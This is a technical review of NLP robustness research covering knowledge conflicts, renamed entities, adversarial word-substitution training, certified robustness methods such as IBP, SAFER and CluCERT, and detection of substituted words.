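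A reader usually has to combine what the text says with other knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

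They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and then asked whether one event causes another. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known fact | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds a new fact | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts a known fact | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | About 50% |

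Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy to about 90% with added facts, but barely helped with contradictions. Some errors may be due to unclear questions, such as the cactus question, where a person might also doubt that a bigger desert makes cacti grow. Yamin and colleagues also suspect that companies train their models to stick to known facts, which would make them resist false premises.

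A model faces similar demands when a passage contains one false name. If a program moves the Battle of El Alamein from Egypt to Peru, the model must accept the new location and still use its knowledge that Peru is a country. But conflict between the text and what a model has learned can't fully explain the drop in performance after renaming. Although the models tested in MemoReason did worst on partly altered documents, most of their drop remained when everything was invented.

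### Does knowledge depend on a particular name?

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's knowledge is tied to one exact name. If it were, the model would lose that knowledge under any other name, even a person's nickname. They asked 13 LLMs for the same fact under different names, without a passage, so the models had to answer from memory. The 15,888 pairs of names came from Wikipedia redirects, which send readers from an alternative title to the main article.

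One of the models, Pythia-12B, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ but gave "actor" for Jack Back, a pseudonym of his. It gave the right birthplace for both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". Across the 13 models, answers changed least with spelling variants and more with aliases and abbreviations. Initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially hard. Sometimes the less common name worked better. Pythia gave the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one when he was called "Pepillo II".

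Models were more accurate when the name used appeared often in their training data, and also when the person or thing appeared often under all its names combined. Nishida and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge depends only partly on the name used. This complicates the control that replaces Saint Peter with Simon Peter, because the passage stays true but the model may lose access to some of its knowledge about him. A drop in accuracy could therefore still come from lost knowledge as well as from an unfamiliar name.

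Recognising that a word is a name is a separate skill. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open LLMs to mark the names in a text and label each one with its type. To check whether the models had memorised which label goes with which name, they replaced the labels with symbols, such as B instead of "person". Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, and they concluded that the models don't depend on memorised pairs of names and labels.

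The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion, because the names stayed the same. A model that has already learned that Albright is a person only has to learn from the fine-tuning examples that B now means "person". The errors also suggest that earlier learning matters. Llama 3.1 8B marked "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, apparently because it had already learned that the Permian is a region, although the dataset's rules label such uses "miscellaneous". Names given the wrong type made up 38% of its errors, compared with 29% for an older BERT-based system.

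When Yan's team changed the names, both their name-recognition program and their reading models did worse with less typical ones. Unfamiliar names were therefore a real difficulty for the fine-tuned models of 2021. There is less evidence about LLMs, and ALIAS suggests that the drop in performance varies from model to model.

### Should a reader ignore what it knows?

Whether a drop counts as a fault also depends on what a reading model should do. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that background knowledge can help, but expect the model to reason from the passage. Answering from memory is a different task, and a model that relies on memory will do poorly on questions about new people and facts that have changed. Longpre's team adds that when a search system shows a user the document behind an answer, the answer should agree with that document so that the user can check it.

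However, a model that ignores everything it knows will accept false text. Longpre and colleagues concede that a model "may have good reason to doubt" text with nonsensical replacements. When they replaced a date or number with a name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions, which they see as partial protection against planted misinformation. *Three Regimes* cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it read plausible text that contradicted the right answer.

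*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) points out that some facts change over time, which also affects whether a model should rely on the document or its memory. A recent document is a better guide than memory to who runs a company, but one that says the US declared war on Taiwan in 1917 probably contains an error.

Much of the dispute goes away if the prompt specifies whether the model should answer from the document or from memory. MemoReason told models to use only the document, so an answer from memory was clearly a mistake. Without such an instruction, a model that answers "Germany" may have processed the passage correctly but favored what it learned in training. The test then measures how much the model relies on the text rather than whether it can read it.

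Invented names also avoid the dispute, because a model has no facts about Velanthor that it could reasonably prefer to the text. But a lower score with invented names isn't necessarily a fault in the model, since using knowledge of French history to understand a difficult passage about France is good reading. In that case, the drop shows how much that knowledge contributed to the original score, which matters to anyone who plans to use the model on subjects it doesn't know.

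### Controls that would separate the explanations

No published renaming test includes all of the following controls, but each would help to rule something out.

- **People answer the renamed questions without seeing the originals.** Questions they can't answer are faulty, and the researchers can drop them. Grading should also accept any correct form of a name.
- **The model answers the original questions without the passage.** If losses occur mainly on questions it can answer this way, memory or background knowledge is the likely cause.
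- **The test includes passages about obscure people.** A model has little knowledge of them to lose, so any drop would come mostly from the new names or from faults.
- **The new names vary in familiarity but are equally long for the model.** Real but obscure names, pronounceable invented names and random strings would show how much strangeness costs.
- **Some replacements contradict known facts and others don't.** The names should be equally familiar in both cases, so that only the conflict differs.
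- **Researchers sort the wrong answers.** The old answer suggests recall, while another name from the passage suggests a failure to find the right person.
- **Some questions are known to be in the training data and others are new.** Fine-tuning on half of the questions, as in ALIAS, provides the first kind, and passages written after the model's training provide the second.
- **The prompt states whether the passage overrides outside knowledge.** Running the test with and without this instruction would separate distrust of the text from an inability to read it.

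Asking the questions without the passage is probably the best first test, because it needs no new data and works on any model. It can't distinguish a memorised answer from a good guess, but it would show whether a drop is concentrated in questions the model could already answer without the passage.

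## Training and guarantees against meaning-preserving changes

If harmless changes to a text alter a model's answers, an obvious remedy is to train the model on such changes. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the model's total error on the training texts as small as possible. Adversarial training instead minimises the error on the worst allowed version of each text:

min over θ of Σ [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(x′, y; θ) ]

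Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a training text, and y is its correct answer. The loss L measures the model's error, and S(x) is the set of allowed versions of x, such as all those made by replacing words with listed synonyms.

The inner maximum is the hard part to compute. For images, one small step along the gradient gives a usable approximation, but for text, a small step away from the vector for "good" usually doesn't land on another word, so finding the worst version takes a search. At TextFooler's rate of about 1,134 queries per IMDB review, one pass through the 25,000 training reviews would need 28 million runs of the model for the search alone. Each later pass would need a new search, because training changes the model.

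Faster searches find weaker adversarial examples. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier against a quick character-level attack, but a search that used more computation could still fool it.

### Altered copies and altered word vectors

Data augmentation avoids the search by adding randomly altered copies of the training texts. Jia and colleagues added four copies of each text, with words replaced by randomly chosen synonyms, and tested the models with a version of GeneticAttack. On IMDB, a convolutional network (CNN), which reads short runs of words, got 35.2% of reviews right under attack, compared with 7.9% after ordinary training. Adding up to 64 copies of each review still did not make the model highly robust.

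Augmentation worked better on SNLI, where the best model got 70.8% right under attack, compared with about 40% without augmentation. Text length probably explains much of the difference between the datasets. The attack changes only the short hypothesis in SNLI, but a typical IMDB review had 10^31 allowed versions, and randomly altered copies cover almost none of them.

Augmentation can also teach a model to handle only the specific changes it was trained on. For example, BiDAF, retrained on AddSent, failed when the misleading sentence was moved to the start of the passage.

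A different approach is to alter the word vectors instead of the words. Vectors are continuous, so the gradient works as it does for images. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors, the approximate worst change of size ε is:

r = ε · g / ‖g‖

The model then trains on both the original vectors and the shifted ones, which doubles the number of training examples. The shifted vectors normally don't correspond to any real text. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a variant that allows shifts only towards existing words, so that researchers can interpret the shifts.

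Yang and colleagues, whose 2019 study measured BERT on AddSent, combined this method with virtual adversarial training for reading comprehension. Virtual adversarial training looks for the shift that most changes the model's predictions, so it doesn't need the correct answer. F1 rose by 1.0 points to 92.4 on ordinary SQuAD questions, by 1.4 points to 72.5 on AddOneSent and by 2.5 points to 63.5 on AddSent.

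The model's F1 rose most on AddSent, where it had much more room to improve, but the gap to a perfect score shrank by only 6% there, compared with about 12% on ordinary questions. The researchers conclude that the model mostly became better at reading in general and gained little protection against misleading sentences.

The method improved ordinary accuracy, especially on examples with many rare words. On SQuAD2.0, F1 rose by 0.9 points for examples with the fewest rare words and by 2.2 points for those with the most. Many names are rare words, so this kind of training might also help with renamed passages, as entity masking did with random strings, but the study did not test this.

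### Checking every substitution at once

Certified robustness is a proof that no allowed substitution changes a correct prediction. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one search found no such substitution. Testing every version of a text separately is rarely possible. A text with ten replaceable words and five options for each, including the original word, has 5^10 = 9,765,625 versions, and the IMDB review with the most versions in Jia's experiment had 10^271.

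Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers all of them in one calculation by tracking ranges of numbers through the network. Jia and colleagues adapted it from image recognition. For a classifier with two labels, it works like this:

1. List the allowed substitutes for each word. Jia's team based its lists on the substitutions that GeneticAttack allows.
2. For each coordinate of the word's vector, find the lowest and highest value among the original word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
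3. Calculate the possible range of each number in the next layer. For a weighted sum, the highest result uses the top of each range that has a positive weight and the bottom of each range that has a negative one. For a product of two ranges, the extremes are among the four products of their endpoints.
4. Repeat this for every layer. If the whole range of the final score lies on the correct side of the decision threshold, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction.

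The proof can fail even when the model is robust, because the box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. Suppose "good" has the vector (1, 0), its only substitute "fine" has (0, 1), and a toy model predicts "positive" when the coordinates sum to more than 0.5. Both words' coordinates sum to 1, so the prediction never changes. But the box lets each coordinate vary separately from 0 to 1, so the sum can be anywhere from 0 to 2, and IBP can't certify the prediction.

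With ordinary training, the ranges become so wide that IBP can prove almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore included them in the training objective:

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · highest possible loss according to IBP

The weight κ balances the two. The boxes start small and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy (the share of test examples with a proven correct prediction) by five points.

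The table shows results for the CNN on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns, because the attack may miss some errors and the proof may fail to certify some robust predictions. After IBP training, the two figures are nearly equal. The remaining failures were mostly on reviews the model had already been unsure about. It had given the correct label a probability above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model changed its answer, for example, when "I've finally found a movie worse than" became "I've finally discovered a movie worse than".

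The main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered text, which fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for one of the SNLI models. Each training pass also took two to four times as long. Checking the proofs for 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

### Voting over random substitutions

IBP needs access to the network's internals, and Jia's version assumes one vector per word, which rules out models such as BERT that split words into pieces. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, use a method called randomised smoothing, which needs only the model's predicted labels:

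1. For each word, collect the words that a chain of synonyms connects to it, and keep the 100 most similar.
2. Make 5,000 copies of the text, replacing each word with a random member of its set.
3. Have the model classify every copy, and take the most common label as the prediction.
4. Calculate how far an attacker could shift the vote.

The fourth step depends on how much the sets overlap. If an attacker replaces "good" with "fine", the random copies now draw from the set for "fine", so the vote can change only to the extent that the two sets differ. Let q be the share of a word's set that it has in common with the set of its least-overlapping synonym. For a text of L words, no label's share of the vote can then move by more than:

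Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

The attacker can lower the winner's share by Q and raise the runner-up's by Q, so the certificate requires:

winner's share − runner-up's share − 2Q > sampling error

With two labels, 5,000 copies and a 1% significance level, the allowance for sampling error is 0.046. Suppose 95% of the copies of a review get the label "positive" and 5% "negative", a lead of 0.90. If ten words each have an overlap of 95% and the rest have 100%, 2Q is 0.80 and the review passes. With eleven such words, 2Q is 0.86 and it fails.

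Film reviews have hundreds of words, so the method can work only if most of those words have an overlap of exactly 100%. A word has full overlap whenever its chain of synonyms contains fewer than 100 words, because every word in the chain then has the same set. Allowing larger sets gives more words a full overlap but damages the text more. With a CNN on IMDB, ordinary accuracy was 88.5% and certified accuracy was 65.6% with sets of up to 20 words, 88.1% and 81.2% with up to 100, and 67.5% and 65.1% with up to 1,000.

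SAFER's best result was a certified accuracy of 87.35% for BERT on IMDB. An ordinary BERT had 91% accuracy on the original reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. A certified prediction is also correct on the original text, so smoothing lowered BERT's accuracy on the original reviews by at most about four points. SAFER did much worse on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, where a CNN had 24.9% certified accuracy, compared with 14.0% for IBP. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because each certificate requires running the model 5,000 times.

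### Limiting how quickly the output can change

A third approach is to make the model change its output only slowly as the word vectors change. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend an earlier method called GBM, which puts upper limits M on the slopes of the model's output. S-GBT adds upper limits T on the curvature, which measures how quickly the slopes themselves change. If δ_j is the change in the j-th vector coordinate, the change in an output F is at most:

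Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

Training adds the limits M and T to the loss, which pushes both down. The researchers derived formulas for CNNs and for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads words in order. They tested both types of network on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten categories.

The paper says that S-GBT gives tighter guarantees than GBM, but the second term can only make this bound looser. If M limits the slopes everywhere, the first term is a valid bound by itself. Any benefit must therefore come from how the curvature penalty affects training.

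The paper's main result, a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for the CNN on Yahoo, is the model's accuracy under one synonym attack, measured on 1,000 questions it had classified correctly before the attack. This figure is not certified either. The CNN's accuracy without an attack was only 63.3%, so it would get about 57% of all questions right under attack. With standard training, its accuracy without an attack was 72.6%.

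The reported 23.4-point lead over GBM may also come from counting accuracy differently. The paper reports about 76% accuracy under attack on IMDB for a CNN trained with IBP. This is close to Jia's 75.0%, which is a share of all reviews. Counting only the reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack would raise Jia's figure to about 93%. If the GBM figure of 67.3% is also a share of all questions, S-GBT's 57% is lower.

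In the same comparison, the IBP-trained CNN scored 76% under each of three attacks that normally take their synonyms from different sources. This is some evidence that IBP training carries over to other lists of synonyms, although the setup may have restricted all three attacks to the same neighbours.

### What a guarantee covers

A certificate from IBP or SAFER applies only to the listed substitutions. A synonym missing from the list, a typo or an extra sentence can still change the prediction. Jia and colleagues suggest that IBP could also handle typos, but they did not try it, and they leave inserted and deleted words to future work. Neither study tested its models against other kinds of changes.

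The certificate also assumes that every listed substitution leaves the correct label unchanged. But crowd workers found that GeneticAttack, on which Jia's team based its lists, often changed the meaning. If a substitution turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, the certificate guarantees that the model will still wrongly label it favourable.

Chains of synonyms are especially risky because meaning can drift from one word to the next. Jia and colleagues considered giving all connected words the same vector, which would have made the model perfectly robust to their substitutions. But this would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". SAFER draws its random replacements from similar chains. It defines synonyms more strictly and keeps only the most similar words, but drift in meaning may still explain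 why accuracy fell so much with sets of 1,000.

A shorter list of allowed substitutions makes robustness easier to prove, but the proof then covers fewer attacks. Under TFAdjusted's strict limits, attacks rarely succeeded even against an ordinary BERT.

### Certificates for large language models

IBP is impractical for a commercial LLM, but smoothing can work through the model's public interface. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5. The method first uses an LLM to rank the words of a text by importance and drops the least important. It then makes 1,000 copies, each of which keeps a random selection of the remaining words and replaces the others with synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote among the model's answers for those copies.

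The result is a certified radius, the number of words that can change without affecting the answer. The table shows the average radius for CluCERT and SelfDenoise, an earlier method in which an LLM fills in hidden words.

| Dataset | Task | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of short film reviews | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | Topic of news stories | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 0.92 | 1.16 |

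The grouping step accounts for less than half of the improvement, since CluCERT scored 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05 without it. CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise because it looks up synonyms instead of getting them from an LLM.

These radii are weaker guarantees than they appear. For a text of n words, of which each copy keeps s, the method certifies d changes if:

winner's share − runner-up's share > 2γ · [1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)]

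C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n, so the part in brackets is the chance that a copy keeps at least one of the changed words. The factor γ is the chance that the model's answer then differs. The theorem defines γ as a worst case over all possible changes, which Wang and colleagues can't calculate. They use the winner's share of the vote instead, and justify this by assuming approximate independence. If the real γ is higher, the true radius is smaller than the reported one.

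The proof also assumes that a changed word has no effect on copies that don't keep it. But CluCERT replaces a hidden word with one of that word's synonyms, so the change can still affect those copies. The certificate covers only the shortened text, and an attacker who edits the original might change which words the LLM keeps.

Unlike the IBP and SAFER certificates, this one has no list of allowed substitutes, so in principle it covers any replacement word, including those that should change the answer. For example, changing "twice" to "half" in an arithmetic problem alters one word, so a certificate with a radius of one implies that the model's answer will stay the same. If the certificate were sound, it would prove that the model is overstable.

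CluCERT's protection extends only partly to misspellings. In a separate test with Vicuna, a small open LLM, the misspelling attack DeepWordBug still succeeded on 31.2% of SST-2 reviews and 26.9% of AG News stories, compared with 47.4% and 42.6% under a simpler smoothing method that only hides words. Accuracy on unaltered text with CluCERT was 91.0% on SST-2 and 84.3% on AG News, but the paper gives no results for Vicuna without a defence, so CluCERT's effect on accuracy is unknown. Dropping unimportant words lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on AG News and did not lower it on SST-2.

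### Training LLMs to give stable answers

Virtual adversarial training suggests a way to train an LLM for stability. Instead of shifting the word vectors, the developer gives the model two wordings of a question and penalises any difference between its answers:

loss = L(x, y) + λ · D(answers to x, answers to x′)

D measures how far apart the two distributions of answers are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty can be computed without knowing the correct answer, so it can be used with any question that has good paraphrases. The first term is still necessary, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording receives no penalty. Faulty paraphrases are more harmful in training than in testing, because they teach the model to ignore real differences in meaning.

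The choice of paraphrases also affects what the model can learn. *Hallucination-R1* proposes training as well as testing on the wordings that expose factual mistakes. This reintroduces the search used in adversarial training, with a paraphrase generator instead of a synonym list.

Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), proposes a measure of how much an LLM's output changes after small edits to its input. However, the defences it tests are against malicious instructions and hidden triggers, so the results don't show whether they help a model handle ordinary rewording.

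### Detecting substituted words

Instead of changing the model, a developer can try to catch altered texts before relying on its answer. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, do this with ELECTRA, a language model whose pretraining included learning to spot words that another model had replaced. Their detector has four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates the probability that each word (or piece of a word) is a replacement.
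2. The detector hides the five most suspicious ones.
3. The classifier processes the text with and without them.
4. If its confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3, the detector flags the text.

An attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter" in one news item, and BERT's prediction went from "Sci/Tech" with 97% confidence to "World" with 54%. Hiding the suspicious words restored "Sci/Tech" with 96% confidence.

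Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on BERT classifiers for IMDB, AG News and Yelp. With the threshold set to flag 10% of unaltered texts by mistake, it caught 96–100% of the texts altered by each of four attacks. These included BAE and TFAdjusted, so the detector catches more than clumsy substitutions. It needs no examples of attacks for training, so it is likely to work on other word-substitution attacks. They did not test it on typos, paraphrases or added sentences. The detector also needs a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the text.

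The detector doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, but it raises false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are altered, it would catch about 98 of them and also flag 990 normal ones, so only 9% of its warnings would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. The attackers in the study didn't know about the detector. An attacker who did could search for a text that keeps its wrong label even when the five most suspicious words are hidden.

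Renamed passages would be a harder case. The researchers note that the most suspicious words in normal text are typically proper nouns, rare entities and connecting words. Hiding a name seldom changes whether a review is favourable, but in extractive reading comprehension the name may be the answer. The detector could therefore flag an ordinary passage because it had hidden the words the model needed.
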